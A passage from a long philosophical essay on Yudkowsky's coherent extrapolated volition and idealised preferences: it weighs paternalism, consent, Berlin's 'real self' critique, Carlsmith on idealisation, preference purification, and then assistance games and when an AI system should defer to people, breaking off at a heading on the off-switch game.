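Under the remaining clauses, the AI may act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", but it should leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made. Wishes "cohere rather than interfere" when many people's volitions support the same thing and few oppose it. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives Fred a say in which of his desires count, so he could have his hatred left out. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

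Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are makeshift, to describe how far the AI should trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability. The AI might find only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

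If the pension fund's members misread the life expectancy tables, keeping the fund shut might be a short-distance volition. If they would change their minds only after a year of study, keeping it shut is probably a medium-distance one. When spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction) grow too large, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

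### Limits on acting for others

Yudkowsky sets the strictest limit for humans. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, though parents may go further with their children. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. People predict one another badly, and they have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good".

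Under this rule, the firm could not justify keeping the pension fund shut by saying that its staff had worked out what the members really want. But Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to the AI. He imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred orders it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. The example shows that a warning is not always enough, but not that an AI deserves more latitude than a friend. That depends on whether the AI predicts better and lacks the urge to meddle, both of which its makers would have to establish.

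Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need more consensus to steer humanity towards a particular future than to keep it away from one. He thinks an 80% chance that our distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. The AI should discount our future selves' positive instructions more as those selves become harder for us to understand, but still listen to their warnings.

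This protects well against an AI that pushes everyone into its idea of utopia. It protects less well against ordinary paternalism, which mostly consists of stopping people from doing things, as in refusing Roe his drug or keeping the pension fund shut. Several acts of prevention can also amount to steering. If humanity had ten possible futures and small groups blocked nine of them, the tenth would come about without any consensus in its favour.

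Yudkowsky himself had doubts about the rule. Later in the essay, he says that the rules on consensus belong in a good place to live, but should be part of the starting procedure only if they do not make it too hard to agree on better rules. He feared that requiring near-unanimity would leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

### Whose wishes count

Under CEV, how strongly people want something matters as well as how many want it. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, if each wish in the minority counted more than six times as much as each wish in the majority. This could protect a small religious group that cares deeply about a practice its neighbours find mildly annoying, but it could equally help a small group of fanatics, who also feel strongly.

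Coherent extrapolated volition gives no extra votes to its programmers, whom Yudkowsky calls "ordinary shmucks". He tests this position by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear ruining the world. Neither he nor they would want the other to write their own doctrine into the AI. Each would advise the other to rely on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and to include everybody, since neither could persuade the other side to leave its own people out.

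Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't give wise people extra votes, although someone suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual's vision might be better than everyone else's. To find such people, the AI would need a measure of wisdom, and programmers who supplied one would be "taking over the world by proxy". He would rather start with each person's present idea of wisdom and improve it in steps, asking what a slightly better-informed version of that person would count as wise. An extrapolated majority could still choose to give wise people more weight, but he dislikes the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Even the best people might not be good enough. The AI would then have to extrapolate their wishes too, so it might as well include everyone's. This approach answers Estlund's "what makes you boss?" better than an appeal to expertise does, but somebody still has to decide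 what counts as improving a mind.

The AI must not force people's wishes to agree. It may find that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try the steps in two orders, but if those attempts fail, it should give up.

Yudkowsky expects a good deal of agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. He also thinks hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. Indians who hate Pakistanis and Pakistanis who hate Indians have opposing wishes, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. The cancelling works best between rivals of similar size. If two large groups both despise a small one, their hatred adds up, and the victims may be too few to counter it even if they object strongly.

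### Replacing it, stopping it and outgrowing it

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. The system would first work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. If the extrapolation showed that people would object to an AI acting on their extrapolated volitions, the system would shut down.

This power of replacement is his main reason for not giving each person a separate system that serves only that person's volition. A collective system can later hand power to individuals, but if the programmers begin with individuals, nobody can later rewrite the rules for how those individuals interact, so any mistake in the rules is permanent. He also worries that because an infant does not want to become an adult human, a system that served only the infant's own volition might turn it into something else, to its parents'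 grief.

As a last check, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it, but could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky was not sure that a CEV system would need one. His rule was to trust nothing until it demonstrably works better than you do, and he expected a finished theory of AI safety to show what kind of checking that requires.

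The programmers may stop the project but not steer it. Yudkowsky regards tampering with a running coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as taking over the world, but everyone is free to refuse to take part. Until the system is irrevocably in motion, he says, stopping it leaves humanity no worse off than before. If the programmers dislike the result, they may try another definition, but only about three in total. Choosing among three outcomes gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Sixteen attempts would give them four bits, and by then they would be picking a future that suited them.

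Finally, Yudkowsky expects a switch to direct voting "when people are grown enough to handle it". The switch needs no separate rule, because the extrapolation already gives some weight to a person's momentary decision and overrides it when their future self would predictably be horrified by it. As people learn more, their decisions should move closer to their volitions, until a vote and an extrapolation give the same answer. He thinks direct voting is a bad idea now because decisions and volitions are so far apart, so he accepts the immaturity argument's claim about present judgement. Although Yudkowsky describes CEV as "a breathing space to grow up", the essay gives no date for the switch and no test apart from the system's own estimate of that gap.

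People would find it hard to check a CEV system's estimate of what they would want. Yudkowsky guesses that the system would harm humanity if it argued with people or even displayed its reasoning, because they would start asking it for answers instead of inventing their own philosophies. He denies that it would have any moral authority and reserves the right to disagree with it. He would like the rules people live under to be few and easy to understand, but people can understand a rule without knowing why the system chose it.

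### What the safeguards leave open

None of this rules out tyranny, as Yudkowsky admits. Perhaps only 20% of people are kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing. They might also exclude the 20% from the next round of decisions. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to block it in advance because doing so could also rule out something better than he had imagined.

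Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's questioners, was uncomfortable with a system that could coerce people. Yudkowsky replied that either humanity has the power to decide or the programmers do, and that he would be taking over if he wrote a bill of rights into the system himself. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add a bill of rights to the next system, and that most people would then say rights should never have depended on a majority.

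His choice between humanity and the programmers leaves out existing politics. Governments have already agreed on lists of rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and no AI programmer controlled that process. A short list could protect people in the first round, when a mistake might be impossible to undo. It would probably contain some errors that later majorities might struggle to remove. But leaving rights out is also risky, because people who lose everything in the first round may get no say in the next.

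Choosing the procedure is also a choice on everyone's behalf. Yudkowsky writes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers decide how to model learning and whose minds to include, and different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable futures. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. A reader's comment on Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists some rival ways to share out influence: giving equal weight to everyone alive, to everyone who has ever lived or to every creature with a volition, or weighting people by the power they already have. The commenter adds that an equal share would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, so it may not be the best way to avoid a fight with them.

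Bill Hibbard complains in *SIAI CV critique* that Yudkowsky sets aside the politics of who designs the AI. He thinks Yudkowsky implies that only the Singularity Institute can make AI safe, by building it first. The complaint is fair in that most of the safeguards govern what happens after the builders have chosen CEV, and none requires asking the public beforehand whether it wants CEV. A system that restricted people solely for their own good would therefore be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, unless the agreement of their wiser selves counts as consent, which many philosophers would dispute.

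Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats CEV as an example of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a method for finding out what it should do instead of a finished list of values. Bostrom also considers an AI that does whatever is morally right. It would not depend on anyone's wishes, so a majority whose extrapolated wishes were cruel could not mislead it. But it might conclude that morality requires turning the universe, including us, into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. As a compromise, he considers an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated volition as long as this is morally permissible. That would set a moral limit on the majority, but only if there are moral truths and the AI can find them.

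### America in 1800

The Last Judge gives one person in the present a veto over everyone's future. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future". He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Some would be appalled that federal law had ended slavery instead of leaving the matter to the white people of each state. Most abolitionists would be pleased that slavery had ended but would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. A judge from 1800 might well have rejected a much better society. Yudkowsky concludes that something in humanity's future will horrify us too, however good that future is.

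This is a strong argument against treating horror as proof that something has gone wrong, but it leaves out some of the people of 1800. That year's census counted nearly 900,000 enslaved people, about one American in six, and few of them would have rejected the future because it had abolished slavery. The veto looks foolish mainly because we picture a white judge. A better lesson might be to choose judges from among those with the least power, or to have several judges instead of one.

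The example also relies on our belief that America in 2000 was better, but we are products of the changes we are judging. People in a badly degraded future might approve of their society just as much. Arbital says that "not every change is an improvement", giving the example of a civilisation that accidentally drugs itself into permanent bliss while trying to modify its own brains. CEV therefore counts only changes that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. That test is sensible, but a judge looking at a strange future has to work out whether its inhabitants reached it that way, and her horror is a reason to check.

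Suppose that out of 100 possible CEV systems, 80 would lead to good futures and 20 to bad ones, and that a cautious judge rejects 24 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones. Most of her vetoes are mistakes, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But only two of the 58 systems she approves are bad, so the risk of a bad future falls from 20% to about 3%. Whether this is worth it depends mostly on what happens after a veto. If the programmers can try again, a mistaken veto causes a delay. Yudkowsky thought that delay could be deadly, because somebody careless might build a superintelligence first.

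Arbital illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. If they build a CEV system instead and look at the result, they may override it because it contains too few glorious deaths. If they refuse to look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests a stricter Last Judge, perhaps a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer answers 0 to reject the outcome, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the rejected future. But in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg argues that such a check does not make it less urgent to choose a good goal. He thinks nobody has a reliable way to tell good goals from those that would lead to something far worse than extinction.

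### What Yudkowsky later changed

The 2016 Arbital account still presents CEV as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal and have it work. It advises against CEV for a first advanced AI, because the system would act alone on an open-ended mission, and because even "know more" is a difficult and value-laden instruction. It proposes that the first system perform a limited task that removes the immediate danger, with CEV as what everyone might agree in advance to try next.

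On most matters where people's volitions disagree, such as pizza toppings, the AI should leave people alone. Where it has to settle a conflict, Arbital suggests bargaining. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the underlying idea, which Bostrom first suggested in 2006. A person torn between moral theories acts as if each theory had delegates in an internal parliament. In Arbital's version, the delegates represent people and can spend most of their influence on the issues they care about most. A small number of committed vegans could then protect animals if everyone else cared only a little about being able to hurt them.

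Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, which he describes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The delegates bargain as though a random draw would settle the matter if they failed to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to put everyone else in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0, the draw is worth this much to everyone else:

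$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

Everyone else would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in exchange for not hurting the others. In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that this is more than enough reason not to bargain from a random draw. He wrote that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

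Cederborg suggests that a wish about Steve should count only if it expresses concern for his well-being, or if he would approve of counting it. This would stop the torturers but not the paternalists, because the paternalists' wishes do express concern for Steve's well-being and so would count whether he approved or not.

The account also has a new answer to the worry that most people might be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI would work out the volition of the people who had contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and use it to approve or reject the result for all humanity. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the new result failed the same test, the system would shut down.

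A bare veto fits Yudkowsky's earlier view that builders may refuse to proceed but may not choose the outcome. The second attempt goes further by not counting some people's wishes. The account's defense is that anyone who would override others cannot complain of being overridden, which is a fair answer to would-be tyrants. But the contributors decide by vote when this happens, so the people who build the AI would have a say that nobody else gets.

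Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic. His MIRI essay *AGI Ruin* (last revised in May 2025) calls CEV "unworkable" for a first attempt, because what the AI would have to learn is far too complicated. The main alternative is corrigible AI, which would let people correct it or shut it down even though its goals don't exactly match theirs. He thinks this is somewhat less hopeless but would still probably get everyone killed. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the claim in its title about any superintelligence that a company or group builds with methods remotely like today's (quoted in MIRI 2025). CEV gives no support to a developer who wants to build superintelligence now, against the public's wishes, because even Yudkowsky, who proposed it, does not believe that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence carry it out.

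## Is a wish you would have if you were wiser still your wish?

Coherent extrapolated volition depends on idealised preferences, the wishes people would have if they were wiser. If those preferences are people's own, an AI that acts on them overrules nobody, and the charge of paternalism fails.

In an imaginary country, most people belong to a strict faith. Only believers pay a certain levy, which an AI system spends for them. They vote to spend it on shrines, though it could also pay for better clinics for them. The system forecasts that if they spent five years studying the history of their scriptures and living among people of other religions, most would lose much of their faith and prefer the clinics. It can follow the vote or the extrapolated wish. Apart from the believers' children, nobody else has a stake in the decision.

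### The wiser self as an adviser

The case for following the extrapolated wish starts from an account of what is good for a person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his situation. On this account, what is good for A is what this idealized version of him, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear liquids instead.

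Railton asks what A+ would want for A, not what A+ wants for himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that he designed the account this way to avoid a known error, that of forgetting that improving a person can change the thing we are asking about. A+ knows everything and has no use for a library, but A may need one badly. A commenter on the forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes the same point by noting that you can advise a friend to see a film you have no wish to see again. The post itself had argued that knowledge replaces people's values instead of revealing them. A hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief might, with another upbringing, have been a vegetarian mathematician, but that doesn't mean he secretly wants to prove theorems. The commenter replies that the mathematician's job would be to advise the hunter-gatherer, and she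 could advise him to hunt.

In the shrine case, a believer who had lost her faith would not want a shrine for herself. But if she imagined living as her devout self, among devout neighbours and with her parents' funerals still to come, she might well want that self to have one. The system predicts what informed believers would want for themselves, but Railton's account depends on what they would advise for the believers as they are now.

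Even from a forecast of that advice, the system would learn only what is good for the believers. According to Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton's term for what A+, the fully informed version of a person A, wants A to desire is "objective interests", and serving someone's interests does not require her agreement. To show that what is good for her also has her permission, defenders usually appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give under better conditions.

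John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing the rules of their society would authorise others to act for them if they were too young, ill or badly injured to choose for themselves. A guardian should follow the person's own settled aims as far as anyone knows them, and must be able to argue that the person will accept the decision once their reason develops or returns. Gerald Dworkin made a similar proposal in 1972. He compared a parent's restrictions to a bet that the child will later see their point, and thought rational adults might agree in advance to restrictions that protect them from their own lapses, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast.

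This is a good justification for treating an unconscious patient, but the believers are awake and can reason. Rawls considered a very similar case, in which a psychological process could convert two sane people to each other's religious beliefs against their wishes, and both would later hold their new beliefs sincerely. He said that nobody may do this to them, because later agreement excuses interference only where reason has evidently failed. The AI system would not convert anyone, but its position is worse in one respect, because the believers would keep their faith and miss their lost shrines, whereas Rawls's converts would at least approve of their new lives.

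The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a hypothetical contract was "no contract at all". If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before you found out what it was worth, no court may make you sell it at that price on Wednesday. The believers' case is the reverse, because it appeals to what they would agree to if they knew more. That makes the imagined agreement better evidence of what is good for them, but they still haven't agreed to anything.

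### Berlin's "monstrous impersonation"

People often feel divided between a self that plans and a self that gives way to impulse. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes how this harmless idea can become an excuse for tyranny. He grants that coercing people is sometimes justified for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. But he objects to the further claim that they already want the goal, because their "real" self wants it. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

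An official who backs the clinics could tell the believers either of two things:

- Clinics would be better for you than shrines.
- Clinics are what you really want.

If he says that clinics would be better for them, he admits that he is going against their wishes and owes them a justification. They can reply that he is wrong about what is good for them, or that the decision is theirs even if he is right. But if he says that clinics are what they really want, he has nothing to justify, and no reply can count against him. Even if angry believers protested outside his office, he would take it as proof of how far they have strayed from their real selves.

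Berlin adds that people can take the real self to be something larger than any one person, such as a tribe, a church, or "the great society of the living and the dead and the yet unborn". A single volition for all humanity raises the same worry. Some believers would remain devout however much they studied, and the official could still tell them that "we" want clinics.

A defender of idealised preferences can reply that correcting someone's mistake is often not impersonation. Fred, who asked for box A when the diamond was in box B, already wants the diamond, so we aren't inventing a wish for him. Perhaps the believers are like Fred. They want shrines because they think God commands it, and if no god exists, their request also rests on a mistake.

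But box B gives Fred what he was looking for, whereas the believers were looking to serve God, and the clinics don't give them that. The new information would take away that purpose, and their health, which they had ranked lower, would take its place. The wish for clinics therefore belongs only to the people they would become.

The defender has a stronger case if she accepts Berlin's distinction. She can say that clinics would be better for the believers, admit that choosing them overrules the vote, and argue that the benefit justifies doing so. This would be hard paternalism, which Arneson thinks is sometimes justified, and Berlin's objection doesn't rule it out. Berlin objects to using an idealised preference as a substitute for consent. Such a preference can still be evidence of what is good for a person, though several philosophers doubt that the evidence is reliable.

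### Can anyone compare all the lives?

Railton's adviser has to know what different lives are like from the inside, because a description of prayer or parenthood leaves a great deal out. In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single informed viewpoint could include all of this knowledge. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of life are open to her. Her ignorance of them is part of what her life is like, so an adviser who remembers them cannot know her life at first hand.

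The adviser might try living the lives one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next. If she instead forgot each life before starting another and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have memories formed under different standards and no obvious standard for comparing them. Rosati adds that how people respond to information depends on their character. An adviser therefore needs some character to judge at all, and if full information has changed hers completely, it is unclear why the original person should listen to her.

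A devout woman prays because she believes that someone hears her. A better-informed version of her who has lost her faith, acting as her adviser, remembers the same prayers as talking to no one. An adviser who had studied just as much and kept her faith might remember the secular years as a time of separation from God. Both advisers know the facts, but each judges the other's life by standards the other would reject. The adviser who lost her faith may also dislike the person she used to be, as some people who leave a religion do, and that would make her a poor judge of what is good for that person.

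The best answer to Sobel and Rosati is that nobody needs to rank every possible life. A person can tell that her life would go better without toothache whatever else she values. An AI could also consult two advisers, the lapsed believer and the informed but still devout one, and act only where they agree. Both would presumably want a shrine's roof repaired before it collapses on pilgrims. But they would disagree about whether to have shrines or clinics, so the AI would have to follow the vote on that question. This is roughly how coherent extrapolated volition should treat disagreement, but the approach gives up the hope that idealised preferences could settle the questions that divide people most.

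### Does the order of the arguments matter?

Reflection may lead the same believer to different conclusions, though the example has so far assumed only one. Suppose she will read two books, one showing that her scriptures contain historical errors and the other arguing that believers never needed to take them literally. If she reads about the errors first, she may leave the faith and later dismiss the other book as an excuse. If she reads the other book first, the errors may hardly trouble her. Either way, she will have read the same two books. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that much of ordinary life is like this. For example, you might meet someone who loves the Stoics, follow her to Delaware, and start reading Seneca.

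Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, makes the problem more precise. Suppose the basic facts leave the believer with six considerations against her faith and four in favour, and she then hears a long series of arguments. People tend to trust arguments that fit what they already think, so let the chance that each new argument counts against her faith equal the share of her considerations that already do. The first argument has a 60% chance of counting against it. If it does, the share rises to seven in eleven, and the next argument has a chance of about 64%.

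If she went on for long enough, the share would settle down and stop moving. But it would settle at a different value each time we started her again from the same point. The probability that doubts end up outnumbering reasons for faith is

$$P=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{9}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{9}=\frac{382}{512}\approx 0.75$$

So in about a quarter of runs, the same believer with the same starting facts would end with her faith ahead. An AI that simulated her reflection only once would see it settle and could easily mistake the result for what she really wants. Chance matters less when she starts with more considerations. If she began with sixty against and forty in favour, doubt would end up ahead about 98% of the time.

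One reply is to run the reflection many times in many orders and act only where nearly all the runs agree. Yudkowsky's measure of spread would show how much they agree. This is a sensible precaution, but it works less well for a nation. If the believers each reflected alone, chance differences between them would average out, and the system could safely predict that about three quarters of them would become doubters. But Yudkowsky wants people to grow up together. If they all heard the same speakers and argued with one another, most of the country might move to the same side, and which side could be as hard to predict as a single person's choice.

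### Who decides what counts as wiser?

The system's forecast involved historical scholarship and contact with other religions. The believers might instead have proposed five years of prayer and silence in a monastery, which their tradition regards as the way to see clearly. Whoever chooses between these two processes largely decides between shrines and clinics.

Idealisation is supposed to turn a person's tangled desires and habits of thought into a definite set of values. Carlsmith's main objection to idealised values is that no independent truth about the person's values shows which idealisation is right, because on this view their values are whatever the idealisation produces. He considers three ways of choosing one.

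Some way of idealising a person's wishes might be correct whatever that person thinks of it. Full information is the most attractive candidate, but a being that had it would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light and cannot explain their appeal. Carlsmith himself could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he doubts there is a fact about whether that would be a mistake. Knowing all the facts also wouldn't settle how to weigh one desire against another. A believer who knew everything would still have to decide how much loyalty to her ancestors should count.

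Perhaps a person's actual attitudes should decide how we work out what she would want if she were wiser, but people have conflicting attitudes about this too. Some would choose methods that kept them ignorant for ever, as religious believers might if they chose to reflect only in a monastery. A person who cares about something may also have good reason to reject a method that would make her stop caring about it. Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, turns its readers into egoists. He can foresee that after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes, but that doesn't settle whether he should read it.

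The remaining option is to choose the method of idealisation using the attitudes the person would have after idealisation. Carlsmith finds this circular, like using whichever voting system is best to choose a voting system.

He also gives the obvious reply that the details may not matter. Nearly all of his possible wiser selves would agree that he should not spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about the patterns of light. Many philosophical ideas are useful despite vague edges. This seems right, and it means that idealised preferences can rule out terrible choices. It doesn't help much with the levy, because some plausible wiser selves would pay for a shrine.

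Anyone who still thinks the system should build the clinics can check whether the idealisation is what persuades them by reversing the case. Suppose a mostly secular country votes for clinics, and a system correctly forecasts that after five years of study and contemplation most of its people would become devout and want shrines. If the extrapolated wish has authority in the devout country, it has the same authority in the secular one. A reader who would build the clinics in both countries is relying on her own opinion of religion.

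### "As judged by themselves"

Economists have a milder version of this idea, in which the planner only corrects slips of attention and willpower, and nobody becomes a different person. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made "nudges" famous, recommend presenting options in ways that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so it may as well be fruit. To claim that this follows the customers' own judgement, she has to know what they would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

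Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always an answer to what a person would want if they were wiser. They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said what they would sell it for. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It seems irrational for the value of a mug to depend on whether you already own it, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

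Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and a being called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how good the cake will taste and what it will do to his arteries. The rules of reasoning don't determine how to weigh taste against health, so he too might take whichever is at the front without making a mistake. If consistency required him to have a fixed preference, he might have to make one up, and they think such a preference would be latent in Joe only in "the most tenuous sense". In their view, economists who purify preferences are picturing an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

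The same thing could happen with the levy. Suppose the ballot has two options, shrines and clinics, and 70% of voters choose shrines when shrines are listed first but only 45% when clinics are. If the order only ever moves people towards the first option, then 45% want shrines either way, 30% want clinics either way, and the 25% who follow the order decide the majority. The system could say that this 25% would choose clinics if they paid full attention, but it has no better evidence for that than for their choosing shrines. It could put the options in random order, or ask people to vote again after a discussion. If it lists clinics first because it thinks clinics are better, it should say so, and not attribute the choice to the voters.

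Purification is harmless in cases like Fred's. For example, Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, people who buy at the higher price have probably made a mistake, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden borrowed the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who disputed several of their criticisms. In their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Hausman treats purified preferences as evidence about welfare, much as Berlin would allow, and is wary of nudging. More recently, *The Econ within or the Econ above* has argued that preference purification can do without an inner agent if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than that she reasons correctly,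 though it accepts that challenges remain.

One difficulty is that conflicting attitudes can usually be made consistent in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage once preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of the same sum, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated his own theory of decision, and he could have restored consistency by reversing either one. After reflection he reversed the second and felt that he had corrected an error. An economist correcting his preferences for him could not have used the theory to predict which one he would give up. Likewise, a believer whose faith conflicts with the historical evidence can become consistent by giving up the faith or by reading her scriptures less literally.

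### Does it matter whether they would agree now?

Suppose the system tells the believers what it has forecast, and they still vote to let it follow their extrapolated wish. Perhaps they value truth above comfort but do not trust themselves to face it. They would then be like Odysseus, who knew about the Sirens when he asked to be tied to the mast. Building the clinics would respect their decision, even if many of them grieved over the shrines.

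People's agreement to have their wiser wishes carried out counts for much less if they haven't seen the forecast of what those wishes would be. Devout people may vote for a system that does whatever they would want if they knew more because they are sure that more knowledge would confirm their faith, even though the system's forecast shows that it would not. Relying on their votes would be like operating on a patient who signed the consent form expecting a different operation. Any public vote on coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem, since nearly everyone expects their wiser self to agree with them.

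If the believers refuse, a defender's reply that their wiser selves would approve of the procedure adds almost nothing, because approval that a procedure itself produces cannot show that the procedure was legitimate. Carlsmith observes that someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could also make him grateful for it. The believers' present view of the procedure therefore matters even if it is badly informed, and a system that builds the clinics against their refusal overrules them.

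One worry is that this protects ignorance, because people who refuse to learn would never agree to a procedure that depends on learning. But their refusal is only a reason against acting on the forecast, and the system can still publish it with the evidence behind it. Carlsmith suggests treating our possible wiser selves as advisers whom we can consult and reject. A believer who read the forecast might change her mind, or she might decide she didn't want to obey a version of herself who no longer prayed.

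Since the money comes from individual believers, the system could also let each one choose where her share goes. Those who trusted their wiser selves could pay for clinics without committing their neighbours' money too. Many decisions about powerful AI would be harder to divide among individuals.

The extrapolated wish is a stronger reason to overrule a vote to fund shrines forever, with no way for later voters to change it. If most believers would come to regret that vote, the system has a good reason to build this year's shrines but refuse to make the funding permanent. This would still overrule part of the vote, but believers could choose shrines again every year.

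## When should a machine that learns our values defer to people who may be wrong?

The believers' AI system correctly predicted their wiser wishes. A real system would have to infer what people value from incomplete evidence and would sometimes be wrong, just as people sometimes choose things that do them no good. Since 2016, computer scientists have used simple mathematical models to study when such a system should defer, that is, leave a decision to a human even when its own estimate favors a different choice.

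### Serving preferences the machine does not know

Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method in which a program watches what somebody does and infers her goals, usually assuming that she pursues them well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to build helpful machines. First, a robot that learned from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, and simply copied that goal, would try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as she can teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do about a burnt pot.

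In what is now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences at the start. Both therefore gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who proposed the idea, later built his book *Human Compatible* (2019) around it. He wants machines to aim only to satisfy human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to treat human behaviour as the main evidence about them.

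In one of their examples, a woman makes two items by hand, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considers only her own two items, she should make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumes she is doing this learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects her to be teaching makes 50 of each, worth 50. What the robot should infer from her choice depends on whether she meant it as a message. Votes are similarly ambiguous, since a person may back a hopeless candidate to worry the main parties without wanting him to win.

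Watching people's choices can reveal only so much about what they want, even when they choose perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses choices that suit more than one goal. Suppose a member of the pension fund leaves her savings alone. She may want security, or she may not care either way, in which case she would leave them alone half the time. If a system starts out treating the two explanations as equally likely, seeing her choice raises the probability that she wants security to only two thirds, so it would do better to ask her.

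Until recently, researchers mostly studied assistance games in very small worlds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a newer system, Assistance Zero, that helps a player of the building game Minecraft who could have any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals. This is progress in inferring what one person is trying to build, but it doesn't show what the system should do when that person is making a mistake.

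### The off-switch game

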